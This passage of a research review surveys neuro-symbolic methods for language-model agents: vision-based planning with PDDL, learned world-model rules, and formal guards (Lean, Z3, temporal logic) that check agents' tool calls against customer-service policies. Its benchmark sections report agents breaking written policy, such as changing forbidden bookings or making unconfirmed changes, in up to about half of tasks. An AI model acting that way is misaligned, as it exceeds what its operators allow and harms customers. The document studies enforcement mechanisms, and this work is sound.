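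He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, isolated the step from images to symbols. They gave GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B a correct domain file, an instruction, and photographs of the scene. The models wrote the problem file, and Fast Downward looked for a plan. One test used photographs of real blocks, taken from four angles by a camera on a robot arm.

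Every problem file had correct syntax, but this did not guarantee a working plan. The study recorded separately whether the planner found a plan and whether that plan reached the goal from the true starting situation, which could reveal that a model had misread the photographs. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. For example, a model might record that a block was on the table but not that nothing was on top of it, so the planner couldn't move the block. Reading the starting situation was the main bottleneck for Qwen, whereas GPT-5.2 identified those facts about as accurately as it identified the goals.

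Both models did much better with the planner than when they wrote plans directly from the photographs. However, He and colleagues limited each output to 1,024 tokens, and they suggest that the direct plans were poor because this left too little room for reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a reasoning model would plan from photographs with a higher token limit.

Another option is to train a separate network to recognise each fact, much as Harnad proposed for horses, but this usually takes many labelled images. *Act-to-Ground* (Lymperopoulos and Liu, 2025) instead gets approximate labels from the planning domain. If a robot successfully grabs a glass, the domain's rules imply that its hand was empty just before and holds the glass just after, so images from those moments can serve as training examples. A planner based on satisfiability solving works out labels that fit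 both the rules and the robot's experience. This saves people from labelling images, but someone still has to write the rules, and a wrong rule would presumably produce wrong labels.

### Exploration followed by constrained search

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete system that goes from camera images to finished household tasks. The system first explores to gather facts, then plans from them without looking at more images.

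During exploration, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives the robot's view, the names of the objects it needs to find, and the facts established so far. It proposes new facts and picks a move, such as going to the table or opening a cupboard. The harness carries out the move and checks the proposed facts before recording them. For example, it records that the glass is on the table only if views from several positions support this or the robot confirms it by interacting with the glass, such as by briefly picking it up.

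As the language model then writes a plan, software uses the PDDL rules to list every action whose preconditions currently hold, and blocks any token that doesn't continue one of them. For example, while the dishwasher is closed, the model can't write the action that puts the glass inside. After each action, the software updates the facts and rebuilds the list.

An applicable action may still be useless. For example, a robot could open and close the dishwasher forever. The system therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations and spends more effort on promising ones. It favours continuations to which the language model assigns high probability and that score well on standard planning heuristics.

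The resulting plan is always valid in the model. It will also work in the environment if the domain file is correct and exploration has found the right facts. Albinhassan and colleagues measured success in the environment, using two household simulators. They used 200 tasks from VirtualHome, such as loading a dishwasher, and 134 from ALFWorld, some of which require the agent to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away.

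| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Full system, Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Full system, Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct control from images, Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct control from images, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Facts from exploration, then reasoning in text, Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Facts from exploration, then applicable actions only, Qwen3.5-27B | 98.5% | 32.3% |
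| Facts from exploration, then tree search only, Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 29.2% |

The direct agents received the same kind of camera view, the same messages about whether each action had worked, and the same limit on steps. They had no exploration program, store of confirmed facts or formal action model, and the Qwen versions had to choose each action within 128 tokens. Any of these differences could explain their lower scores.

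The last three rows are more informative because those agents planned from the same facts as the full system. They also had a short English description of each action, such as "place a held object in a nearby open container". Reasoning in text from these descriptions failed on most ALFWorld tasks, even with up to about 32,000 tokens. In VirtualHome, restricting the model to applicable actions alone brought success close to 100%. ALFWorld needed both this restriction and the search, probably because its plans are longer, with up to 30 actions.

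The version with only tree search still depended on the symbolic model to score its plans and identify valid ones. It resembles LLM-Modulo because the language model generates plans freely and a formal model evaluates them. With the 27-billion-parameter model, it matched the full system in VirtualHome.

The experiment did not include a version with an ordinary planner. After exploration, the system has a domain file, a list of facts and a formal goal, which is all that a planner such as Fast Downward needs. Successful ALFWorld plans averaged eight actions with the largest model, which is short for a planner, and the tree search already used Fast Downward's heuristics. A planner might have done just as well without any language model in the second phase. The results are strong evidence for combining a symbolic action model with search, but not for having a language model write the plan.

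Albinhassan and colleagues also don't say who wrote the PDDL action models for the two simulators. If people wrote them by hand, someone would have to do the same work for each new environment. A fixed program converted the benchmarks' symbolic goal annotations into PDDL, so the system didn't have to translate a person's request into a formal goal.

Most of the remaining failures came from exploration. Across the three model sizes, about 2% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the agent had missed or misplaced something, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. Only 1% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had found the right facts. The system carries out its plan without checking its surroundings again, so it couldn't adapt if someone moved an object in the meantime.

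In *NeSyPr*, Choi, Kim and Woo (2025) train a small language model on a planner's solutions, and the model then works without the planner. On unseen tasks with changing conditions, they report a success rate 62.1% higher than a symbolic planner's. A symbolic planner can fail when nobody updates its rules to match new conditions. Choi and colleagues also used VirtualHome and ALFWorld, but supplied observations as symbols instead of images. Their agent therefore didn't have to recognise objects visually, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

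### Learning rules from prediction errors

Writing a full domain file is impractical for an environment such as an online shop, where almost any text can appear on a page. A system can instead learn a partial world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small language model with rules in Python. GPT-5-mini writes the rules from groups of wrong predictions, and the system keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on development questions.

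For each candidate next state *i*, the language model gives a likelihood *p*ᵢ. The rules give a weighted total score *E*ᵢ, which is negative if they count against the candidate. The system picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\tilde p_i=p_i\,e^{\gamma E_i}$$

The number γ is one more than the gap between the highest and lowest log-likelihoods. If the rules score the most likely candidate −1 and the others zero, that candidate falls below all the others. A one-point difference in rule scores can therefore override the language model's ranking, however large the gap in log-likelihood. WALL-E, an earlier method, gives the model the rules as text, and the model may not follow them.

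Zhao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about the next state to compare this with ordinary fine-tuning on all the training data. The table shows their results with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Environment | Fine-tuned model alone | Rules alone | Model and rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, simple science experiments | 64.4% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 47.5% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
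| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 80.5% | 81.2% | 87.7% |

In WebShop, nearly all of the improvement came from the rules, but in the other two environments, combining the rules with fine-tuning was clearly better than using either alone. A larger model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, gained less, and on PlanCraft it scored higher with fine-tuning alone (90.1%) than with the combination (88.4%).

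Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better actions. In the only test with an agent, a seven-billion-parameter shopping model received advice based on the predicted result of each possible click, looking only one step ahead. Its average reward over 100 sessions rose from 0.276 to 0.328, while predictions made without the rules didn't improve it. The rules therefore seem to have helped, but much less than the 45-point gain in prediction accuracy might suggest.

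## Does checking an agent's actions against formal rules make it more reliable?

A rule checker only decides whether the agent's next action may run, whereas a planner looks for a whole sequence of actions. Enforced checks reliably stop the violations they cover. Their effect on task success ranges from a gain of about 13 percentage points to a loss of about 8, and seems to depend largely on whether the agent's tools already enforce the rules.

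### Seven failed conversations

Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems* (2026), looked for errors that simple symbolic reasoning could prevent. He read 50 recorded τ²-bench airline conversations in which the agent ran on Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a reasoning model. The agent failed seven of them:

| What the agent did | Would a check before the action have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Treated a booking as less than 24 hours old, and so open to cancellation, because it compared the dates but not the times | Yes |
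| Changed a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids | Yes |
| Failed to cancel a business-class booking that the passenger was entitled to cancel | No, because there was no action to block |
| Handed the customer to a human unnecessarily (two conversations) | No |
| Apparently cancelled three unneeded flights when it should have cancelled two | Only if the third cancellation also broke a rule |
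| Declined to pay compensation, as the policy seems to require, but the answer key expected a payment | No, because a check would enforce the same refusal |

Winikoff classifies the first three as misapplied policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, failed the same three tasks. A block would have prevented only two of these errors. For the third, the agent needed a tool, such as an eligibility function, to show that the cancellation was allowed. Blocking alone would therefore have raised success by at most two tasks in 50, or four percentage points.

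These seven failures may also be unrepresentative. The agent succeeded in 86% of the 50 conversations, but its published score was 71%. If that score covers all 200 recorded conversations, about 51 of the other 150 failed, and Winikoff left those for later work. He also didn't build an agent with checks, so his analysis shows where checks might help but doesn't measure any improvement.

### Which rules a program can check

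Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked how much of a policy could be enforced by software. They first searched 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security for usable policies. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 stated only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. Only five had general rules precise enough to check against the agent's actions, and four of those were about customer service. This shortage helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench.

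They then examined three policies sentence by sentence. Two were τ²-bench's airline policy and a policy from CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the team used language models to write one.

| Policy | Rules for the agent | Rules that software could enforce |
|---|---|---|
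| τ²-bench, airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 (95%) need only simple methods. Most need a few lines of code that compare a request with the database, for example to check that the customer owns the ticket. Others need a fixed output format, a confirmation step that software controls, or a prewritten message. The remaining five, all medical, depend on the order of events or on where information came from.

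The rules that software could not enforce fall into four groups:

| Kind of rule | Example | Why a program has trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | A medical assistant must remain neutral | Tone has no fixed test |
| No invented information | The agent may pass on only what the user or the tools have provided | A program would have to work out what each sentence asserts and trace it to a source |
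| Procedure in conversation | The agent asks for the user's details before the details of the trip | The questions are ordinary text, not tool calls |
| Common sense | The agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks | People can ask in countless ways |

An airline can sometimes replace such a rule with one that software can enforce. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can test this easily, but the rule would deny compensation to someone who writes "I'd like something for the delay". The airline could instead split the booking procedure into stages, each with its own agent, which would enforce the order but require a redesign. In both cases, the airline has to decide whether the precision is worth changing the rule or the system.

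### From a written rule to a decision

Once a team has chosen its rules, software has to combine them into a single verdict on each tool call. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, do this in Lean, the language for machine-checked proofs. Their guard builds a context *c* from the requested call, the relevant database records and the history of earlier events. It then applies this test:

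$$D(c)=\text{allow}\iff\Big(\bigvee_{p}p(c)\Big)\land\Big(\bigwedge_{r}r(c)\Big)\land\Big(\bigwedge_{f}\neg f(c)\Big)\land\text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

A call is allowed only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation finishes without an error.

Suppose a passenger asks to cancel a flight he took on Monday. A permit covers the request because cancelling is one of the agent's tools. The guard also requires that the passenger has identified himself, owns the booking and has confirmed the cancellation, that the agent has looked up the booking, and that the booking is eligible. The guard refuses because a flight already taken isn't eligible. It also refuses if the flight's status is missing from the database, because the evaluation then fails.

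Engineers call this design fail-closed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, made the opposite choice for their hand-written airline checks. If a check crashes, the agent's call goes ahead, so the crash can't block a legitimate customer but can let a violation through.

Sankar and colleagues also proved that the program evaluating the rules always agrees with the formal definition of their policy language. The proof excludes a large class of bugs in the guard. It doesn't show that the 45 rules match the written policies, because a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand.

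Some rules concern the order of actions. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write these in a form of linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point from now on", and F means "now or at some later point". For example,

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

means that the agent must eventually cite a source after every search. Software can't enforce this rule while the agent is working, because the agent might still add the citation later. Only when the run ends can it report a violation. By contrast, a rule that the agent must look up a booking before cancelling it is enforceable. If the agent requests the cancellation first, nothing it does afterwards can put the steps in the right order, so the harness can block the request immediately.

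Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used the solver Z3 to check an airline agent's actions against policy. When the agent requests an action, GPT-4o reads the conversation and fills in the facts that the rules need, such as when the customer made the booking. Z3 then tests whether allowing the action is consistent with those facts and the policy. If GPT-4o gets a fact wrong, the verdict can be wrong even if the rules are perfect.

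Translating the policy was difficult. When a language model wrote the formal version directly, the result often didn't run. Feeding the errors back for repair produced code that ran but left out many rules. A commercial tool from Amazon Web Services covered about 95% of the policy, according to a language-model judge, but many of its rules were too weak. One of them stated that the airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. With *h* for "booked within 24 hours" and *a* for "cancellation allowed", this is

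$$h\rightarrow a$$

For a booking made two days ago, *h* is false and the formula places no restriction on *a*. Z3 can make *a* true without contradicting anything, so the forbidden cancellation goes through. In ordinary language, people take "you can cancel within 24 hours" to mean that they can't cancel later unless another exception applies. The formal version has to state this:

$$a\leftrightarrow(h\lor k\lor b\lor i)\land\neg u$$

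Here *k* means the airline cancelled the flight, *b* that the ticket is business class, *i* that insurance covers the customer's reason, and *u* that the customer has already used part of the booking.

Winston and colleagues corrected such rules by hand, partly by running the benchmark to find weak ones. That is a sensible way to debug a policy, but they later measured the agent on the same tasks they had used to adjust the rules.

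### How far violations fall

Hong and colleagues tested agents with programs that either blocked rule violations or only recorded them. The prompt included the full written policy in both conditions. When the programs only recorded violations, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of the airline tasks. GPT-5 did so in 20%, and the team couldn't classify another 10%. GPT-5 also broke such rules in 21% of CAR-bench tasks, 23% of MedAgentBench tasks, and 62% of 50 medical tasks written to provoke violations.

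With the checks on, the violation rate was zero in every case. This was guaranteed, because the same programs blocked violations and defined what counted as one. If a check encodes the policy incorrectly, the agent can break the real rule and still show zero violations.

Sankar and colleagues found far fewer violations on τ²-bench. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks. In 1,390 unguarded conversations, they found at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 conversations (2%). With the guard there were none, again by construction. Most of the gap between this 2% and Hong and colleagues' 20% to 52% probably comes from how the two teams counted. Better models can't explain it, because some of these Qwen models are tiny.

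Hong and colleagues counted a task as unsafe if any call would have triggered a check, whereas Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that ran and changed the database. Their unguarded agents made close to 600 calls that failed some rule, but most of these did not run or changed nothing. Many were attempts to use tools that belong to the customer, such as the settings on a phone.

They also left out customer confirmation, because they couldn't tell afterwards whether a customer had agreed. This omission matters because 338 of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped were changes the customer hadn't confirmed. Hong and colleagues checked for confirmation and also counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply information that a check needed.

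Finally, Hong and colleagues used only airline tasks, while 228 of the 278 tasks in the Qwen experiment came from the retail and telecoms domains. The retail tools already refuse many forbidden actions, so fewer violations can reach the retail database.

Yu and colleagues, whose compiler turns written policies into checks, used a different measure, the share of database-changing calls that break a rule. They counted violations against a separate reference set of rules, so an error in the enforced rules could show up in the results. Their agent ran on the open model Gemma-4-26B.

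| Domain | Violations without checks | Violations with checks | Permitted changes without checks | Permitted changes with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 119 | 113 |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 423 | 542 |

The last two columns, calculated from the others by subtraction, are encouraging. Airline agents made far fewer changes with the checks on, but almost all of the changes they stopped making were forbidden. In retail, agents made more permitted changes. The totals don't show whether each change was the one the customer wanted, but the checks clearly didn't work by stopping agents from making changes altogether.

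How often the agent breaks the rules without checks depends heavily on how the rules are interpreted. The airline rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% when the same conversations are judged under a looser reading of the confirmation rule.

Winston and colleagues report a smaller improvement. About half of their agent's changes were invalid without the solver, compared with 29% with it. They seem to have counted any change that the benchmark didn't expect as invalid, which would include permitted changes to the wrong booking. GPT-4o's mistakes in extracting the facts may have caused some of the other invalid changes. Their agent also made fewer correct changes with the solver than without it.

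No study measured violations of the whole policy reliably. Sankar and colleagues came closest by asking a language model to judge each conversation, including on rules that their guard doesn't cover. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded conversations and 6.5% of guarded ones in which the agent received an explanation after each refusal. The team reviewed the 88 flagged conversations in the guarded group and found some real gaps, such as transferring customers to a human too early, but also mistakes by the judge. In 18 cases, it flagged roaming on a phone line that the database correctly recorded as abroad.

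Across these studies, enforced checks removed all or nearly all violations of the rules they could express. Agents still violate rules that the checks can't express, and nobody has a good estimate of how often.

### What agents do after a refusal

After a refused action, the agent can correct the request, take a step it missed, tell the customer no, or try the same thing again. Sankar and colleagues compared telling the agent only that the call had not run with naming the broken rule and giving a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Agents repeated the same call and were refused again 30% of the time without an explanation and 22% of the time with one.

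Explanations also helped agents recover, meaning that they met the missing requirement and then completed the action. They did this for 9.1% of refused actions with an explanation and 5.5% without one. Both figures are low, partly because many of the actions should never have gone ahead. The team sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
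| Use one of its own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change a detail of the request | 252 |
| Nothing, because it had already done the action | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

Software might make some of these corrections. For 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail, a search program in Lean found a version of the request that the policy allowed, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these versions sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran on saved conversations, so the agents never received the suggestions.

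Elkoussy and Perez tested how strict a harness should be. Their tasks were artificial procedures with up to 50 tool calls, such as running one function on every item in a list and choosing the next function based on the result. The tools did simple arithmetic and had neutral names like "tool_a", so agents couldn't rely on subject knowledge. Each model did 360 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the harness only recorded violations. In the second, it blocked a violating call and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, it blocked violating calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

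The compliance score is the share of rules that the agent satisfied, with more weight on rules about the order and number of calls:

$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

| Model | Recording only | Block and warn | Block, then end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
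| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the average rose from 0.76 to 0.85. The two models whose compliance fell had the highest scores without enforcement. Ending the run led to lower compliance than warning for six models, and three of them scored lower than with no enforcement. An agent that has to stop early can't complete the remaining steps, so it also breaks the rules that require those steps.

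These gains probably overstate what an ordinary policy check would achieve. Elkoussy and Perez generated each task's rules from its correct sequence of calls, so a warning could steer the agent towards the answer. An airline handling a new request wouldn't have the correct sequence in advance. Even with this help, blocking and warning raised the share of correct final answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

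Models that follow a procedure more closely do not necessarily give more correct answers. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.874, but answered only 43% correctly. In a medical check or a security procedure, the steps may matter as much as the answer, but in other tasks better compliance can do very little for the user.

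### Whether agents complete more tasks

The main comparisons of task success give mixed results. All of them used enforced checks, and the agent received a reason for each refusal.

| Study and model | Tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% | p = 0.001, repeated with the same result |
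| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% | p = 0.02, not repeated |
| Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o | Airline | 36% | 48% | p = 0.18 |
| Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 | Airline | 68% | 70% | p = 1.00 |
| Sankar and colleagues, five Qwen models | Airline | 68.8% | 71.2% | No separate test |
| Sankar and colleagues, five Qwen models | Telecoms | 73.3% | 75.8% | No separate test |
| Sankar and colleagues, five Qwen models | Retail | 73.9% | 66.0% | No separate test |
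| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Retail, eight tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% | Not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 | CAR-bench | 59% | 72% | p < 0.01 |
| Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 | MedAgentBench | 59% | 67% | p < 0.01 |

With GPT-4o, Hong and colleagues' agent completed six more tasks with the checks than without them. But if, for example, it completed ten tasks only with the checks and four only without them, an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.18, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 18% of the time if the checks had no effect. With GPT-5, the difference was one task.

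The medical comparison in the table gives the agent the same eight tools with and without checks. But in the benchmark's original design, where the agent writes its own database requests, GPT-5 completed 64% of the tasks. The checked version's 67% is not significantly better.

Every airline result is positive, although some of the gains could be due to chance, and both retail results are negative. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tools handle forbidden requests. The airline's cancellation tool carries them out. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error, so the agent had no sign of a problem. A check prevents the change and often leaves the database as the task requires. In retail, the tools already have their own checks, so a second one adds little and may block legitimate actions.

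Their data fit this explanation. On the 26 airline tasks where a check blocked something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. On one task, in which a customer gave false information to get a cancellation, agents with checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

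The quality of each check mattered more than the number of checks. The team compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly. In a test with five checks, removing the cancellation check lowered success, while removing any of the other four raised it.

Overblocking may also explain some of the retail losses in the Qwen experiment. Sankar and colleagues included a rule that an agent could modify each retail order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy, and this rule alone stopped 158 calls. Some losses may also have occurred because the language model that simulated the customer's confirmation screen sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly.

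The agents had the written policy in both conditions, so access to it can't explain the gains. But these experiments don't separate the effect of blocking an action from the effect of explaining the block. Sankar and colleagues provide some evidence on this by also testing refusals without explanations. Across all domains, success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Only the drop with bare refusals was statistically significant (p = 0.007, versus p = 0.21 with explanations). On airline tasks, bare refusals left success almost unchanged at 68.0%, and the small gain appeared only when agents received a reason.

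Hong and colleagues' checks also changed six of the 16 airline tools, requiring the agent to supply extra information such as the customer's ID when cancelling a ticket. Having to provide the ID may have made the agent more careful before any check ran. None of the teams included a sham check to rule out the effect of the interruptions themselves.

The evidence that checks make success more consistent is somewhat stronger. For GPT-4o mini, Reddy and colleagues found that the share of airline tasks completed in all five attempts (pass^5) rose from 8% to 26% with checks. Winston and colleagues saw only a slight improvement in ordinary success, but their agent's success rate fell by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4 with the solver, compared with 40% without it. With Gemma-4-26B, Yu and colleagues found significant airline gains for pass^2 through pass^4 but not for pass^1. With Llama-3.3-70B, the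 gains were significant for pass^1 through pass^5.

Checks are therefore most likely to raise task success when they are accurate and the agent's tools would otherwise carry out forbidden actions without returning an error. So far, all the gains that teams have reproduced, in a second set of runs or with a second model, come from the same 50 airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested their checks on unseen tasks. Where tools already refuse forbidden requests, as in retail, a second layer of checks has so far not raised success and may have lowered it by several percentage points.

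## Does writing the rules or an ontology into the prompt work as well?

A prompt is a good way to give an agent facts it doesn't know, and plain prose has so far worked about as well as a formal ontology for this. But a prompt is much less reliable for rules that must hold every time. GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of Hong and colleagues' airline tasks, even with the full policy in its prompt. Yet some systems that their developers call neuro-symbolic use formal rules only as text in a prompt.

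### An enterprise ontology as text

In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) tested a three-layer ontology from FAOS, a platform for business agents. The role layer describes how someone such as a product manager makes decisions, which figures they watch and how they write. The domain layer defines an industry's terms, the healthy range for each metric and the regulations that apply. The interaction layer records who hands work to whom and who must approve it. Software selects the relevant parts and adds them to the prompt as text.

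The test had 50 questions, ten each from financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. All the questions were in English. Each model answered every question three times in each of four arms:

| Arm | What the model received besides the basic prompt |
|---|---|
| Ungrounded | Nothing |
| Prose | Eight paragraphs about the industry, roughly 2,000 tokens, taken from the documents behind the ontology |
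| Ontology | All three layers, roughly 2,800 to 3,200 tokens, with headings, labelled entries and metric ranges |
| Ontology and judge | The same text as the ontology arm, plus a quality judge that scored the finished answer |

The experiment had 1,800 runs, 600 each with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded all the responses, including its own, against an answer key drawn from the ontology's source documents.

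The ontology clearly helped on two of the four measures. Metric accuracy is the share of figures in an answer that fall within the ontology's ranges, and for Claude it rose from 0.37 to 0.74. Role consistency, which measures how well an answer matches the role's decision patterns, figures and style, rose by 0.27. Both gains were significant for all three models. Regulatory compliance, the correct citation of regulations, improved significantly only for Qwen. Correct use of terminology didn't improve significantly for any model.

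Some of this gain is unsurprising because the ontology defined the metric ranges and the role's habits, so a model without it had to guess the grading criteria. The results show that models use the information they are given, which is useful to a company with its own targets and procedures, but they are weaker evidence that the agents reasoned better. Tuan and Sanyal also haven't compared the grader's scores with those of human experts.

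No symbolic component checked the answers. Tuan and Sanyal propose a validator that would test whether an answer's terms, figures, handoffs and regulations match the ontology, but they haven't built it. It would first have to translate free text into logic, which they acknowledge is error-prone. The judge in the fourth arm could flag a poor answer but not change it, and that arm did no better than the arm with the ontology alone.

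### Structure or information?

The prose arm makes it possible to ask whether the ontology's formal structure mattered. These are Claude's average scores across the four measures:

| Industry | Ungrounded | Prose | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
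| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Prose did at least as well as the ontology overall, with about a third less text. With Claude, the two formats did not differ significantly on any measure. Across all three models, the ontology significantly beat prose only once, on role consistency with Gemma. So most of the gain seems to come from the information rather than the format. But each measure covered only 15 or 20 questions, too few to show that the two formats are equally good.

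The prose and the ontology also may not have contained exactly the same facts. On a question about how long insurance underwriting takes, Claude scored 0.07 with no added text, 0.00 with prose and 0.69 with the ontology, most likely because the eight paragraphs of prose left out the relevant figure. A cleaner test would rewrite every ontology entry in ordinary sentences and keep the two texts the same length. Tuan and Sanyal leave the equal-length comparison to future work.

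On some well-known topics, the ontology made answers worse. On a question about the levels of PCI-DSS, a security standard for card payments, Claude scored 1.00 without help and 0.42 with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added text displaced what the model already knew. But Claude still scored 1.00 with the prose. On "combined ratio", a standard insurance term, prose raised the score from 0.81 to 0.93, while the ontology lowered it to 0.50. Added text alone can't explain these drops, so the ontology's format, length or particular content must have contributed.

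The same comparison weakens the study's conclusion that grounding helps most where a model's existing knowledge is weakest. The ontology's average gain was about 0.29 in the Vietnamese industries and 0.12 in the other three, while the gains with prose were about 0.29 and 0.21. Some of the ontology's gap therefore comes from how poorly its text did in financial technology and healthcare. Local regulations and internal targets would probably still help more than standard textbook definitions.

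Other experiments also suggest that format matters little for short reference texts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on generated facts about thousands of fictional guilds, creatures and solar systems, presented as prose, plain lines, formatted lists or tables. With texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, many times the length of the FAOS text, the models answered at least 98% of recall questions correctly in every format. Format made a difference in longer texts, but no format was consistently best. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 38% of the facts from plain lines and 82% to 87% from each of the other formats, but at 512,000 tokens Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines.

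Having the right content in the prompt matters much more than having structure. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes agents that first write a specification of what a good answer must contain. Specifications drawn from the task's own material helped. Generic or shuffled ones did worse, and a mismatched specification was worse than none. A shuffled specification has just as much structure, so structure alone can't have produced the gain.

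*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) reports that a coding agent followed rules better when they looked like code, such as commands to run, than when they were ordinary descriptions. This observation comes from development rather than a controlled comparison. A command also specifies exactly what to run, so it may contain more information than the description it replaces.

### Formal policies that never run

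VERAFI, a system for answering questions about company accounts, has rules written in formal logic. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) use a language model to turn accounting and regulatory requirements into more than 80 rules in SMT-LIB, a language that solvers such as Z3 can read. One rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. Each rule also has a version in near-English.

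Akinfaderin and Subramanian write that they embed the policies in the prompt "as contextual guidance" instead of checking answers against them. They describe including both versions of each rule, but their published algorithm and prompt insert only the near-English one, so the formal expressions may not reach the model. They instruct the agent in the prompt to use the rules "to internally verify your calculations", and no solver runs the rules, so the only check is the model's own judgement.

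A software check for the rule on return on assets would be easy to write. The agent could submit the net income, the assets at the start and end of the year, and its answer. The software would recompute the ratio and reject an answer that didn't match. This would catch a calculation that used only year-end assets, but not a figure copied from the wrong line.

A language model graded the answers at each stage of the system:

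| Stage | Factual correctness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for relevant passages | 33.3% | |
| A second model reorders the passages | 52.4% | 19.1 |
| An agent with a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% | 38.0 |
| Policies added to the prompt | 94.7% | 4.3 |

Most of the improvement from 52.4% to 94.7% comes from the agent and its tools. The calculator and Python interpreter are symbolic in the broad sense, but they belong to the "agentic" stage. The stage that Akinfaderin and Subramanian call neurosymbolic adds only text. Web search may account for much of the agentic stage's gain, because the original search found only about two-thirds of the relevant passages.

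Even the last 4.3 points may not come from the policies. In the appendix, only the prompt with policies also includes instructions to give a "clear, concise" answer, leave out unnecessary detail and write something that reads like a professional report. Any of these might have raised the score. The test also seems to have been very small. The retrieval hit rates are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 questions, and 4.3 points would then be about one question.

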